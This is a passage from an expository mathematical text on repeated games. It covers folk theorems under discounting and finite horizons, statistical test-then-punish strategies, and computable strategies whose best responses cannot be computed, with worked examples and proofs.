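because they get −1 now and an average of 1/2 afterwards. A player who holds instead gets 0 now and faces the same punishment in the next round, which is worth δ times the same amount. Striking is therefore better whenever the amount is positive, which means whenever δ is above 2/3. The comparison is identical for a player whom the public draw has told to strike on the original path, and nobody gains by striking when the draw says hold. With δ = 0.9, one round of mutual punishment succeeds where the growing punishments failed.

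In other games, the punishment has to last long enough to cancel the largest gain from deviating, but be short enough that players who are about to begin it still expect more than their minmax. A player who deviates during the punishment gets at most the minmax in that round, because the opponent is already minmaxing them, and delays the return to better payoffs. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that this works for every feasible profile strictly above the minmax in every two-player game, once δ is close enough to 1. The proof requires the strict inequality because a player whose payoff on the original path was only the minmax would gain nothing by returning to it.

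### Punishments that require randomising

If players have to randomise to punish, the others see only the actions they take, not the probabilities. Here is a variant of Matching Pennies in which this matters:

| Biased pennies | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, 5 | −1, 3 |
| **Tails** | −1, 2 | 1, 0 |

The row player wants to match, as before. The column player earns 2 more from heads than from tails, whatever the row player does. To hold the row player to the mixed minmax of 0, the column player has to toss a fair coin. But the column player would rather show heads than toss, and the row player can't tell from a single round of heads whether the coin was tossed.

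Fudenberg and Maskin solve this by making later play depend on which action the punisher took. For two players, they reward the costlier action with a small probability of switching to a stage-game equilibrium. Suppose the players of biased pennies are to return after the punishment to a path that averages (0.2, 4.2). The stage-game equilibrium, in which both show heads, pays the column player 5, or 0.8 more. If the column player shows tails in the last round of the punishment, a public draw switches to this equilibrium forever with probability p. The column player is indifferent between heads and tails if

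δ · p · 0.8 = 2(1 − δ)

For δ = 0.99, p is about 2.5%. The column player is then willing to toss the coin. If a player takes an action that should have had zero probability, the other player sees it at once and treats it as a deviation.

This compensation has to match the discount factor exactly. For δ = 0.98, p would have to be about 5.1%, and if it were 2.5%, the column player would always show heads. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* therefore studies what players can sustain with strategies that remain optimal for all sufficiently high discount factors. It proves that no compensation scheme is robust in this way, so punishers can randomise only among actions that earn them the same payoff in the current round. A folk theorem still holds, with a new minmax that respects this restriction.

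In biased pennies, the column player always earns 2 more from heads than from tails, so the column player never randomises in a robust equilibrium. The row player can then predict and match the coin, which raises the row player's threshold from 0 to the pure minmax of 1. In Harsanyi's game, the threshold stays at the mixed minmax. Each player's equilibrium mix there also minmaxes the other player, and each player is indifferent between the two actions while using it.

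### Rewarding punishers when there are more players

With three or more players, there may be no single action profile in which everyone minmaxes everyone else. Fudenberg and Maskin instead reward the players who punish:

1. The others minmax the deviator for a fixed number of rounds.
2. Everyone then moves permanently to a path that gives each punisher a small bonus and the deviator none.
3. A punisher who deviates becomes the new target and loses the bonus.

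Punishing reduces a punisher's payoff by a limited amount, while the bonus for punishing lasts forever, so patient players prefer to punish. If the punishment requires randomising, the players adjust each punisher's bonus to cancel whatever that punisher gained or lost from their own randomly drawn actions. These adjustments shrink to zero as δ approaches 1.

This works only if the punishers' payoffs can be raised without raising the deviator's. Fudenberg and Maskin guarantee this with full dimensionality, the condition that the set of feasible payoff profiles has as many dimensions as there are players. With three players, the set must be a solid body rather than a flat sheet or a line. The theorem again covers profiles strictly above the minmax.

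They also show that some condition is necessary, using a game in which three players each choose one of two actions. Each player gets 1 if all three choose the same action and 0 otherwise. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing different actions, so everyone's minmax is 0. A Nash equilibrium of the repeated game can give each player an average of only 0.1, because the players can threaten to hold a deviator to 0 forever, although carrying out the threat would also hold the punishers to 0.

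For any discount factor δ below 1, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of this game pays at least 1/4. The proof starts with the fact that in any round, at least two of the three players each choose the same action with probability at least 1/2. The remaining player can choose that action too and earn at least 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4 in that round.

Let w be the lowest payoff in any subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is the same for all three players because their payoffs never differ. Whatever happens after a deviation must itself be a subgame-perfect equilibrium, so it is worth at least w. A player who takes the 1/4 in the first round gets at least (1 − δ)/4 + δw in total. In equilibrium this can't be more than w:

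w ≥ (1 − δ)/4 + δw, and therefore w ≥ 1/4

If everyone tosses a fair coin in every round, each player earns 1/4 and nobody can do better, so the bound is exact. Under limit-of-means payoffs, by contrast, the players can sustain any average from 0 to 1.

If the players use only pure strategies, two of them always choose the same action, so the third can always get 1. The same argument then raises the floor to 1, the maximum payoff. The players must therefore coordinate perfectly in every round, even though the ordinary pure minmax is 0.

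### Players who share the same interests

The feasible profiles of the three-player game lie on a line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), so the game violates full dimensionality about as badly as possible. Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, showed that the real obstacle is more specific. Two players have equivalent utilities if one player's payoff is always a constant plus a positive multiple of the other's:

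u_i(a) = c + d · u_j(a) for every action profile a, with d > 0

Two players have equivalent utilities if they rank all outcomes in the same way, even when chance is involved. Nobody can then punish one and reward the other. Abreu and colleagues proved that if no two players have equivalent utilities, a condition they call NEU (non-equivalent utilities), the folk theorem holds for every feasible payoff profile strictly above the minmax.

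Suppose three players divide one unit in every round by majority vote, with equal shares if no two votes agree. Their payoffs always add up to 1, so the feasible set is a triangle, which has two dimensions rather than the three that full dimensionality requires. But no two players have equivalent utilities. Any two can vote to give the third nothing, so each player's minmax payoff is 0.

Full dimensionality lets the players reward all punishers without changing the deviator's payoff, which is impossible when payoffs have a fixed sum. Abreu and colleagues require only a separate long-run outcome for punishing each player, with each player liking their own punishment outcome least. In the voting game, the deviator could get 0.2 and the other two 0.4 each. A player who helps punish someone else then ends up with 0.4, instead of the 0.2 they would get for refusing.

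To sustain equal division, the other players hold anyone who deviates to 0 for one round. After each round of punishment, a public draw extends it for another round with probability q; otherwise, play moves to the division that gives the deviator 0.2. A deviation earns at most 1, so patient players don't gain from it if 0.2 × (1 + the average length of the punishment) is more than 1. The punishment therefore has to last more than four rounds on average, which requires q to be above 3/4.

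Punishment outcomes like these exist under NEU whenever every player cares about the result at all. For any two players, there are two feasible profiles such that each player prefers a different one. Abreu and colleagues collect these profiles for all pairs of players. To build player i's punishment, they rank the profiles by player i's payoff and take a weighted average, with the largest weight on the profile player i likes least, the next largest on the second least liked, and so on. They use the same list of weights for every player, so each player does worst in the average based on their own ranking.

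Sorin's three-player example, in which discounting rules out (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem requires every player to get strictly more than their minmax. No two players in that game have equivalent utilities, but players 1 and 2 have only one unit to divide and a minmax of 1/2 each. They can't both get strictly more, so the theorem doesn't cover any payoff profile in the game.

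NEU is also necessary in games where no two players can be held to their worst attainable payoffs at the same time. If two players can be held to them simultaneously, it may not matter that they have the same interests. For example, in the two-player version of the matching game, both get 1 if they match and 0 otherwise, and when both toss a fair coin, each holds the other to the mixed minmax of 1/2. Mutual punishment is available in every two-player game, so the two-player theorem needs no condition like NEU.

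Wen (1994), in *The "Folk Theorem" for Repeated Games with Complete Information*, dropped the condition and changed the threshold instead. Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, give the definition. Let N(i) contain player i and everyone whose utility is equivalent to player i's, with payoffs rescaled so that they agree. Then

effective minmax = min over a of max over k in N(i) of max over a_k of u_i(a_k, a_-k)

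Only player i can respond in the ordinary minmax, whereas the effective minmax allows a response from whichever player in N(i) can improve the group's payoff most. In the three-player matching game, all three players belong to the same group, so the effective minmax is 1/4 with randomising and 1 without, the same as the floors in the proof above. The ordinary and effective minmax are equal if no two players have equivalent utilities. The change of threshold does not affect the two-player theorem.

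No subgame-perfect equilibrium gives a player less than their effective minmax payoff, and patient players can sustain every feasible payoff profile that gives each player strictly more. *A Folk Theorem for Repeated Sequential Games* (Wen, 2002) extends this result to stage games in which players may move one after another, again with a strict inequality.

### When everyone knows the last round

In the last round of a finitely repeated game, a subgame-perfect equilibrium can prescribe only an equilibrium of the stage game. If all stage-game equilibria pay a player the same amount, the others cannot threaten that player in that round. Benoît and Krishna's theorem, first proved in 1985, therefore requires each player to have two stage-game equilibria with different payoffs. It also requires some feasible payoff profile to give every player strictly more than their effective minmax. Under these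 conditions, as the number of rounds grows and δ approaches 1, subgame-perfect payoffs approach every feasible profile that gives each player at least their effective minmax. Profiles that give a player exactly the effective minmax are included because the payoffs only need to come arbitrarily close to them.

The Stag Hunt meets the condition, since each hunter gets 3 in one of its two pure equilibria and 1 in the other. The hunters' threat to finish by hunting hare is therefore credible. A single closing round is enough to let them play (Stag, Hare) in the round before, where they get 0 and 2. Either hunter could gain 1 by switching, but would then lose 2 in the closing round.

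The number of closing rounds needed to support these threats stays fixed as the game gets longer, so their effect on the average payoff becomes negligible. In earlier rounds, the players can use the same punishments as in an infinitely repeated game.

Money can provide the final threat if the stage game doesn't. Benoît and Krishna consider a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and defecting against a cooperator gives 5. Before the game, both players pay into a joint bank account that will be worth 8 at the end. After the game, each player names a division of the money, and they get nothing unless they name the same one. Both (4, 4) and any division that gives everything to one player are equilibria of this last step. A player who deviates can therefore lose 4, which is more than the gain of 3 from defecting. In a long game, the deposits can be tiny because they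 earn interest until the end.

Benoît and Krishna use another example to argue that cooperation depends on whether threats are available at the end, not on whether the game is infinite. Mutual defection gives each player 0, mutual cooperation gives each 2, and a lone cooperator gets −3. The game never ends, but the discount factor falls towards 1/2 over time. If a lone defector gets 5, the only equilibrium payoff is 0, even when the players start out extremely patient. If a lone defector gets 4, patient players can sustain any feasible and individually rational payoff. By the grim trigger formula, cooperation needs a discount factor of at least 3/5 in the first case and 1/2 in the second. The discount factor always stays above 1/2, so the second condition is always met, but it eventually falls below 3/5, so in the first case cooperation unravels backwards from that point.

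Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, found that not every player needs two equilibrium payoffs in the stage game. In a three-player example, only player 3 has two, 2 and 3. The others can use this difference to make player 3 choose a particular action for several rounds before the end. With player 3's action fixed, player 2's equilibrium payoff falls from 2 to 1, which gives the others a threat against player 2. Fixing the actions of players 2 and 3 then creates a threat against player 1. Without discounting, player 2 has more than one equilibrium payoff once the game lasts 5 rounds, and player 1 does once it lasts 19.

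Smith calls this condition recursively distinct Nash payoffs and proves that it is necessary and sufficient. If it holds, patient players in a long game can get payoffs close to any feasible profile strictly above the effective minmax. Any players the recursion leaves out get their single stage-game equilibrium payoff in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, however long the game lasts. *A complete folk theorem for finitely repeated games* (2020) characterises the limit of the pure-strategy subgame-perfect payoffs for every stage game.

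Benoît and Krishna's 1987 theorem for Nash equilibria does not require credible threats, so for each player it needs only one stage-game equilibrium that gives that player strictly more than the minmax. It covers every feasible profile at or above the minmax. The costly punishment game has only one equilibrium, (Hold, Hold), which gives each player 1, above the minmax of 0. Over three rounds without discounting, the players can strike in the first round and hold in the other two, for a total of 1 each. Each player threatens to strike until the end if the other holds in the first round, which would leave the deviator with a total of 0. This is a Nash equilibrium with an average payoff of 1/3, while the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is to hold in every round. The example shows that recursively distinct payoffs are not necessary for the Nash version, contrary to Smith's remark.

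*Finitely repeated games* (González-Díaz, 2006) characterises the payoffs that Nash equilibria of finitely repeated games can approximate. The condition uses minmax-bettering ladders, which resemble Smith's recursion, except that a player joins when an equilibrium gives them more than their minmax payoff, rather than when two equilibria give them different payoffs. Once some players have a payoff above their minmax to lose in the closing rounds, the others can use that threat to dictate their actions in earlier rounds. With those actions fixed, the smaller game among the remaining players may have an equilibrium that gives another player more than their minmax payoff. That player then joins, and the process repeats.

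The only stage-game equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma gives both players exactly their minmax payoffs, so the finitely repeated game fails all of these conditions and neither recursion can begin.

A little doubt about the opponent can restore cooperation. Fudenberg and Maskin suppose that each player has a small probability of being "crazy", meaning here that they cooperate until somebody defects and then defect forever, whatever the payoffs. If this probability is 1%, a player with n rounds left who defects gets at most 4 + (n − 1). One who cooperates until somebody defects gets at least

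0.01 · 3n + 0.99 · (n − 1)

The second amount is larger once n is at least 200. The players therefore cooperate until at most 200 rounds remain, and in a long enough game their average payoff is close to 3. The same argument applies to any feasible profile that gives every player strictly more than a stage-game equilibrium does. With more elaborate kinds of craziness, Fudenberg and Maskin can approximate any profile strictly above the minmax in a two-player game.

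They suggested that economists could judge an equilibrium by the kind of irrationality needed to support it. Benoît and Krishna disagree, because they found that a single kind can support all the outcomes. Their irrational players are indifferent between all outcomes, and the possibility of irrationality needs to arise only near the end of the game. Benoît and Krishna call this "senility".

### Punishing on uncertain evidence

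Randomising during a punishment is manageable because the players can adjust later payoffs. If they have agreed to randomise on the original path, they face a different problem because, as Sorin pointed out, no single action reveals a deviation.

Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026), in *Test-then-Punish*, propose that players follow the agreed mixed strategies and keep running statistical tests of whether the others' actions are consistent with them. When a test rejects consistency, everyone switches permanently to a stage-game equilibrium. Capitaine and colleagues compare this to anti-doping programmes, which track an athlete's blood values over time and impose sanctions when natural variation is unlikely to explain them.

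Such tests make two kinds of error. A false alarm ends cooperation although nobody has deviated, and a missed deviation lets someone profit for a while. In one version of the strategy, the players test after every round with a method that keeps the total probability of a false alarm below a chosen γ, even over infinitely many rounds. The target payoff v then shrinks to no less than (1 − γ)v. Let u be the stage-game equilibrium payoff, b the player's highest payoff and τ the longest expected time until the tests catch a significant deviation. The players are patient enough if

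δ^τ ≥ (b − (1 − γ)v) / (b − u)

Dividing the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma by four gives b = 1, v = 0.75 and u = 0.25. With a false-alarm probability of 1%, the discount factor δ must be at least 0.90 if detection takes 10 rounds and 0.98 if it takes 50, compared with 1/3 when players see every deviation immediately.

*Test-then-Punish* claims in its abstract to sustain any feasible and individually rational payoff, but its punishment is a Nash threat, so the lower bound on the target payoff v is the stage-game equilibrium payoff u, not the minmax. The theorem requires only v ≥ u, but its patience condition is stricter. For δ < 1, that condition can hold only if (1 − γ)v > u, so the target must exceed the equilibrium payoff by enough to offset the losses from false alarms.

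This version yields only an approximate Nash equilibrium, and only against players who deviate in the same way in every round. The other version divides the game into blocks and tests the frequencies of the actions at the end of each block. It deters arbitrary deviations and is approximately subgame-perfect, meaning that following the strategy is nearly optimal except after a set of unlikely histories. Unlike the first version, however, it does not limit the probability that a false alarm will eventually end cooperation.

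## Computable strategies that no computable strategy can answer optimally

The punishments so far respond to deviations that the other players can see or estimate. A player can also punish wrong answers to mathematical questions, and for some sets of questions no computer program gets every answer right. An algorithm can therefore play a repeated game using a strategy that has a best response, but one that no algorithm can carry out. Dargaj and Simonsen generalised the distinction between trivial and non-trivial games to find out which games allow this. Under limit-of-means payoffs, they are exactly the games that are non-trivial for the responding player, provided that this player has at least two actions.

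In what follows, the row player knows the column player's whole strategy and responds to it. Neither player randomises until the last part of the section, so until then "minmax" means the pure minmax.

### Strategies as computer programs

A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite program and unlimited memory. As far as anyone knows, it can carry out every procedure that a real computer can. A strategy is computable if some Turing machine, given any history, halts and outputs the strategy's next action.

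Tit-for-tat and grim trigger are computable, and even a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, can play them. *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines* gives the example of defecting exactly when the opponent has defected more often than they have cooperated. A finite automaton can't play this strategy because it can't keep a count that may grow without limit, but an ordinary program can. Most strategies are not computable, because all programs can be put in a numbered list, but no such list could contain every strategy.

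If the game has a known last round, a known program always has a computable best response. In a 20-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the row player can try all 2^20 (about a million) sequences of actions against the column player's program and keep the best. This search never ends if the game has infinitely many rounds.

### Why trivial games cause no difficulty

In a trivial game, the row player earns M_1, their maximum payoff, by best-responding in each round, so they don't need to search. To find the best response, they run the column player's program on the current history and look through one column of the payoff matrix. This takes hardly more computing than running the column player's strategy.

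In a non-trivial game, the same method guarantees only the minmax. The row player's current action may affect all later rounds, and there may be no program that can compute how.

### An opponent who rewards waiting

Dargaj and Simonsen's first construction is a computable strategy with no best response of any kind. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the column player defects until the row player defects. If this happens in round t, the column player defects in every later round whose number is a multiple of t + 1 and cooperates in all the others.

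After round t, the row player should defect in every round, which earns 1 once and 4 t times in each block of t + 1 rounds. The long-run average is

(1 + 4t) / (t + 1) = 4 − 3/(t + 1)

A row player who defects in the first round averages 2.5. Waiting until round 5 gives an average of 3.5, and waiting until round 29 gives 3.9. While waiting, the row player cooperates against a defector and earns 0, but a finite number of bad rounds does not change the limit-of-means payoff, so waiting one round longer is always better. But a row player who waits forever earns 0 in every round, so for every strategy there is another that does better.

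The construction works in any non-trivial game in which the row player has two actions. The column player punishes with a minmax action and rewards with an action against which the row player can earn M_1. The row player stops waiting when it first plays the action that earns M_1 against the reward. Stopping in round t gives an average payoff of (m + tM_1)/(t + 1), where m is the minmax. This average rises towards M_1 as t grows but never reaches it.

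Discounting removes this problem because a delayed gain is worth less. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the row player should first defect against this strategy in round 2 if δ = 0.9 and in round 8 if δ = 0.99. More generally, every strategy has a best response under discounting. Two plans that agree for long enough have almost the same discounted payoff, so if the payoffs of a series of plans approach a limit, some plan reaches that limit.

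In this example, once the row player defects, their best continuation is to defect forever. Fortnow and Whang constructed a strategy against which the row player has no best continuation after any history. They explain it with the one-sided game in which the column player alone decides whether the row player gets 0 or 1. In each round, the row player can either wait or collect. Waiting for n rounds raises a target payoff by n/(n + 1) times one half in the first spell of waiting, one quarter in the second, and so on. When the row player collects, the column player gives them 1 if their average is below the target. Waiting earns nothing, but at any point the row player can improve on any plan by waiting longer or more often. The same reasoning applies to the Prisoner's Dilemma.

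### Questions that no program can always answer

To play a strategy that has a best response but no computable one, the column player needs to pose questions that no program can always answer correctly. The best-known source of such questions is the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always tell whether another program will halt or run forever. If a program halts, running it for long enough will show that it does, but a program that hasn't halted after a million steps may still halt later.

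Suppose the column player numbered all Turing machines and asked the row player, for each n, whether machine n halts on input n. The row player could answer "it halts" every time and never be caught. The column player would discover that "it runs forever" was wrong once the machine halted, but would never find out that "it halts" was wrong if the machine kept running.

The column player needs questions for which running the machine can expose either wrong answer. Dargaj and Simonsen use two sets:

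A = {n : machine n halts on input n with output 0}

B = {n : machine n halts on input n with some other output}

The question is which of the two sets n belongs to. If machine n never halts, n belongs to neither, and any answer is acceptable. If machine n halts, the column player can confirm the right answer by running the machine for long enough.

Even with this leniency, no program can answer every question acceptably. Suppose one could. It would always halt, with output 1 for every number in A and output 0 for every number in B. It would itself be a Turing machine on the list, with some number k. Now give it k as its input:

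- If it outputs 0, then k is in A by definition, so it should have output 1.
- If it outputs 1, then k is in B by definition, so it should have output 0.

Both cases lead to a contradiction. The two sets are therefore recursively inseparable, meaning that they have no member in common and no program that always halts can accept every member of the first and reject every member of the second.

### An opponent who sets tests

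The column player can turn these questions into a strategy for any non-trivial game in which the row player has two different actions, x and y. As before, the column player has a reward action, against which the row player can earn M_1, and a punishment action, which holds the row player to the minmax m.

1. Rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on are test stages. In round 2^t, the row player should play x if t is in A and y if t is in B. If t is in neither, every action counts as correct.
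2. In every round T, the column player simulates each machine t whose test has already taken place, for at most T steps. If one of them halts and shows that the row player's answer was wrong, the column player switches to the punishment action forever.
3. Otherwise, the column player plays the reward action.

The column player's strategy is computable because each round needs only a finite amount of simulation. By round T there have been at most log₂ T tests, so the work grows only polynomially with the number of rounds.

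The row player has a best response, which is to give the correct answer in every test stage and play a best response to the reward action in all other rounds. The column player then never punishes. The test stages' share of the game tends to zero (there are only 19 in the first million rounds), so the row player's average payoff is M_1, the highest possible.

No computable strategy can do this. Suppose a program for the row player passed every test. We could then decide which side to put a number t on by running this program against the column player's program for 2^t rounds and checking whether the row player plays x in the last round. This procedure would always halt and separate A from B, which is impossible. So every program for the row player must give a wrong answer about some machine that halts. The column player eventually notices, and from then on the row player earns at most m per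 round.

The row player has to answer in round 2^t, before knowing whether machine t will halt. The column player has an advantage because they can check that answer later.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best reply to this strategy averages 4, while no program can average more than 1. No computable strategy of the column player could make this difference larger, because a program that best-responds in each round always secures at least the minmax, m, and no reply can earn more than M_1. The largest possible loss from being limited to computable replies is therefore M_1 − m, which also measures the opponent's power to reward and punish.

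For any given program, the proof also identifies a test that the program will fail. Some machine in the list takes input t and outputs 1 if the program plays x in round 2^t and 0 otherwise. Let k be that machine's number. If the program plays x in test k, machine k outputs 1 on input k, so k is in B and the right answer was y. If the program plays anything else, machine k outputs 0 on input k, so k is in A and the right answer was x.

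That failure may come very late. If the list orders machines by the length of their programs, a procedure of 1,000 bits has a number of about 2^1000, and its test takes place in round 2^k. A program can also store the correct answers to the first million tests in a table. Such programs may play perfectly for longer than any real game could last, but no finite number of rounds affects limit-of-means payoffs. The result is about the infinite game and has no direct bearing on play over any realistic number of rounds.

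### Two different test actions

In their 2020 preprint, Dargaj and Simonsen first describe the test with actions other than x and y. They replace x with an action C_1 that earns M_1 against the reward, and y with D_1, a best response to a column-player action D_2 that holds the row player below M_1. In the Stag Hunt, C_1 and D_1 are Stag and Hare. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Deadlock, both are "defect", because defecting is the best response to everything. Every test then has the same correct answer, so a row player who always defects passes them all and earns M_1 in every round. Always defecting is therefore a computable best response to a strategy that was meant to have none.

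The construction is flawed, but the result still holds for these games. Later in the preprint, when they discuss equilibria, Dargaj and Simonsen require the two test actions to be different and hold the tests in rounds 2^t. These tests are too rare to affect the average, so the test actions no longer have to be good replies to anything. The strategy described above uses this later test.

It does require the row player to have two actions, a condition that the preprint's first theorem leaves out. Take a game in which the row player has a single action, which earns 1 if the column player picks the left column and 0 if they pick the right:

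| Row player's payoff | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Only action** | 1 | 0 |

The game is non-trivial for the row player, since M_1 is 1 and the minmax is 0. But the row player has only one strategy in the repeated game, so that strategy, which is computable, is a best response to everything the column player could do.

With this condition added, the first theorem holds for two-player games under limit-of-means payoffs. If the row player has at least two actions, the following are equivalent:

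- The game is non-trivial for the row player.
- The column player has a computable strategy with no best response.
- The column player has a computable strategy with a best response, but no computable one.

Dargaj and Simonsen again announce "simple necessary and sufficient conditions" in the abstract of the 2023 journal version. The two corrections here apply to the preprint.

### When the tests can be part of an equilibrium

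Setting such tests may greatly reduce the column player's own payoff. In Deadlock, the row player earns 3 by defecting against a cooperator, and the minmax is 2. A column player who rewards correct answers with cooperation holds every program to 2, even though a payoff of 3 is available. But when the row player answers correctly, the column player gets 0 in almost every round, when they could secure 2 by always defecting. A column player who cares about their own payoff would not use this strategy.

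Dargaj and Simonsen therefore ask when a computable strategy without a computable best response can belong to a Nash equilibrium. This is possible if and only if the row player has at least two actions and some equilibrium of the repeated game gives the row player a payoff strictly above the minmax.

The second condition is necessary. Suppose every equilibrium gives the row player a payoff of exactly the minmax. If the column player's strategy in one of these equilibria is computable, the row player can predict the column player's next action and best-respond to it in every round. This strategy is computable and earns at least the minmax. No strategy earns more against the column player's equilibrium strategy, so it is a best response.

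For the converse, the column player adds tests to an existing equilibrium. By the folk theorem, every feasible, individually rational payoff profile with rational coordinates has an equilibrium in computable strategies. The column player starts with one that gives the row player more than the minmax, such as mutual cooperation enforced by grim trigger in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In rounds 2, 4, 8 and so on, the row player answers a question by playing C for x or D for y. In all other rounds, both players continue as if the test rounds had followed the original plan, so a D given as an answer doesn't set off grim trigger. The tests leave each player's average payoff at 3. A wrong answer eventually leads to permanent defection and an average of at most 1, so the row player wants to answer correctly, but no program can answer every question correctly.

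In this equilibrium, the column player's strategy is computable but has no computable best response, so the row player's strategy, which is a best response to it, is uncomputable. If the row player is a program, it eventually fails a test, and both players defect forever, when they could have averaged 3 each under plain grim trigger. The column player has no reason to deviate against a row player with powers beyond any computer, but this gives it no reason to set such tests for an ordinary program.

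### Punishments that end

Permanent punishment may not be credible, so Dargaj and Simonsen use finite punishments for subgame-perfect equilibria. A column player who discovers a wrong answer in round T minmaxes the row player until round T² and then returns to the original path.

Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma the column player discovers a wrong answer in round 100. The punishment lasts until round 10,000. Even if the row player earned 4 in each of the first 100 rounds, their average at the end of the punishment is at most

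(100 · 4 + 9,900 · 1) / 10,000 = 1.03

The average can recover afterwards. But if the column player discovers infinitely many of the row player's mistakes, the average keeps falling back towards 1, so the limit-of-means payoff is at most 1.

A best response can therefore contain only finitely many such mistakes. If a program made only finitely many, adding a table of corrections would give a program that separates A from B. So every program must make infinitely many, and the finite punishments hold it to the minmax as the permanent one did.

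The threats are credible because any history contains only finitely many wrong answers. If both players follow their strategies from then on, every punishment ends and the average payoffs return to those of the original equilibrium. Under limit-of-means, carrying out a finite punishment does not reduce the column player's payoff.

The preprint's formula for these punishments has a small gap. It starts the punishment period when the simulation of machine t would first have halted, even if this was before the test in round 2^t. If the machine halts quickly, the period may therefore end before the row player has answered. Starting the period at the later of the two moments closes the gap. The theorem holds without this repair, because the row player could work out the answers about fast machines by running them.

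With limit-of-means payoffs, the subgame-perfect folk theorem covers the same profiles as the Nash version, so the two kinds of equilibrium need the same condition. For an n-by-m matrix, the earlier polygon test checks whether some equilibrium gives the row player more than the minmax. It takes O(nm log nm) time, and constructing the polygon is the slowest step. The remaining check is that the row player has a second action.

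In every equilibrium of Deadlock, the row player gets exactly the minmax payoff, so no equilibrium contains such a strategy, even though the game is non-trivial. The Stag Hunt meets the condition. The hunters can hunt stag together while the row hunter answers each test with Stag or Hare, and the column hunter punishes wrong answers by hunting hare for a while.

The next table gives the row player's long-run average against the most demanding test strategies. The last column considers only strategies that belong to an equilibrium:

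| Game | Best computable reply | Best reply | Best reply in an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deadlock** | 2 | 3 | No such equilibrium |
| **Stag Hunt** | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 1 | 4 | 11/3 |

The 11/3 comes from repeating the cycle (C, C), (D, C), (D, C), which gives the column player exactly the minmax payoff. Matching Pennies and Rock-Paper-Scissors don't appear because in these games every computable strategy has a computable reply that earns the maximum payoff of 1.

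### How the result developed

The first results of this kind were about the Prisoner's Dilemma. Knoblauch (1994), in *Computable Strategies for Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, showed that under limit-of-means payoffs, one computable strategy has no best response and another has a best response but no computable one.

Fortnow and Whang strengthened the second result in the same year. Permanent punishment makes the comparison slightly unfair, because all strategies do equally badly after a single mistake. Fortnow and Whang wanted a strategy against which programs keep doing worse than necessary, even if one forgives any finite number of early mistakes.

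In this construction, the column player punishes predictability. The game runs in phases of 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, each about as long as all the earlier ones together. The column player assigns infinitely many rounds to each program on the list. Later, once there has been time for the calculation, the column player works out what the assigned program would have done in such a round. If the row player did the same, the column player defects for a whole phase.

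A row player who uses the program on the list always does what that program would do, and so is punished infinitely often. At the end of each punishment, the row player's payoff has been at most 4 in half the rounds and at most 1 in the other half, so the average is at most 2.5. The best reply cooperates if the assigned program would halt and defect, and otherwise defects. It never matches the assigned program, so it is never punished and averages 4, but it requires knowing which programs halt. Every computable reply therefore falls short of the best reply by at least 1.5, after any history, against a column player who needs only polynomial time.

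The figure of 2.5 depends on how long the punishments last. Suppose the column player cooperates except during punishments, and combines the tests in rounds 2^t with Dargaj and Simonsen's punishments, which last until round T². Then no program can average more than 1 after any history, while the best reply still averages 4.

*Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* (Nachbar and Zame, 1996) shows that in a large class of discounted repeated games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, some strategies that a Turing machine can play have no best response that a Turing machine can play. The paper addresses a problem with finite automata, which economists had used to represent players with limited reasoning ability. Every strategy that an automaton can play has a best response that an automaton can play, but an automaton may be unable to find one, while a Turing machine always can.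 The result shows that using Turing machines both to find and to play best responses does not remove this mismatch.

Discounting makes the tests harder to design because the answers affect the payoff. If the correct answer lowers the row player's payoff now, and the column player would discover a wrong one only after a very long simulation, the row player may do better by answering wrongly. According to Dargaj and Simonsen, Nachbar and Zame's strategies also had to form subgame-perfect equilibria, while the earlier strategies for limit-of-means payoffs did not have to. Nachbar and Zame suspected that their conditions on the game were sufficient but not necessary. In 2022, Dargaj and Simonsen settled the discounted subgame-perfect case by characterising the games that have such strategies for all discount factors above some threshold.

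Uncomputability reduces the achievable payoff much less under discounting than under limit-of-means. With δ = 0.9 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, everything after round 57 adds less than 0.01 to the discounted payoff. A program can therefore come within 0.01 of the best reply by searching through all sequences of 57 actions, a very long but finite task. A finite search also suffices for any other positive margin and any δ below 1, though programs can still miss the exact optimum. Under limit-of-means, they can lose the entire difference between the maximum payoff and the minmax.

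### If the opponent randomises

Dargaj and Simonsen's theorems cover only pure strategies. If the column player can randomise, the row player may have no optimal computable reply even in a trivial game, as Fortnow and Whang's example for Matching Pennies shows. The column player is a finite automaton that can toss coins and starts by showing heads. After each round in which the row player shows tails, the automaton moves with probability one half to a state in which it shows heads forever. If the row player shows heads before that move, the automaton enters a set of states in which the row player can average at most 0.

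The row player can't see which state the automaton is in. Showing tails for k rounds and heads from then on gives an expected average payoff of 1 − 2^−k, so a longer finite wait is always better, but showing tails forever gives −1. No best response exists, for the same reason as against the column player who rewarded waiting in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The tests also work in Matching Pennies. Suppose the column player always shows heads until they discover a wrong answer, then tosses a fair coin each round. A row player who answers every question correctly averages 1, while a deterministic program eventually answers one incorrectly and averages 0. This is possible because the maximum payoff of 1 exceeds the mixed minmax of 0, although it equals the pure minmax.

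The same construction works in any game in which the row player has two actions and M_1 exceeds the mixed minmax. If M_1 equals the mixed minmax, some action earns M_1 whatever the column player does, and playing it forever is a computable best response to every strategy. For a row player limited to deterministic programs, allowing the column player to randomise therefore moves the threshold from the pure to the mixed minmax. This argument doesn't show which of these strategies can be part of an equilibrium in which players randomise.

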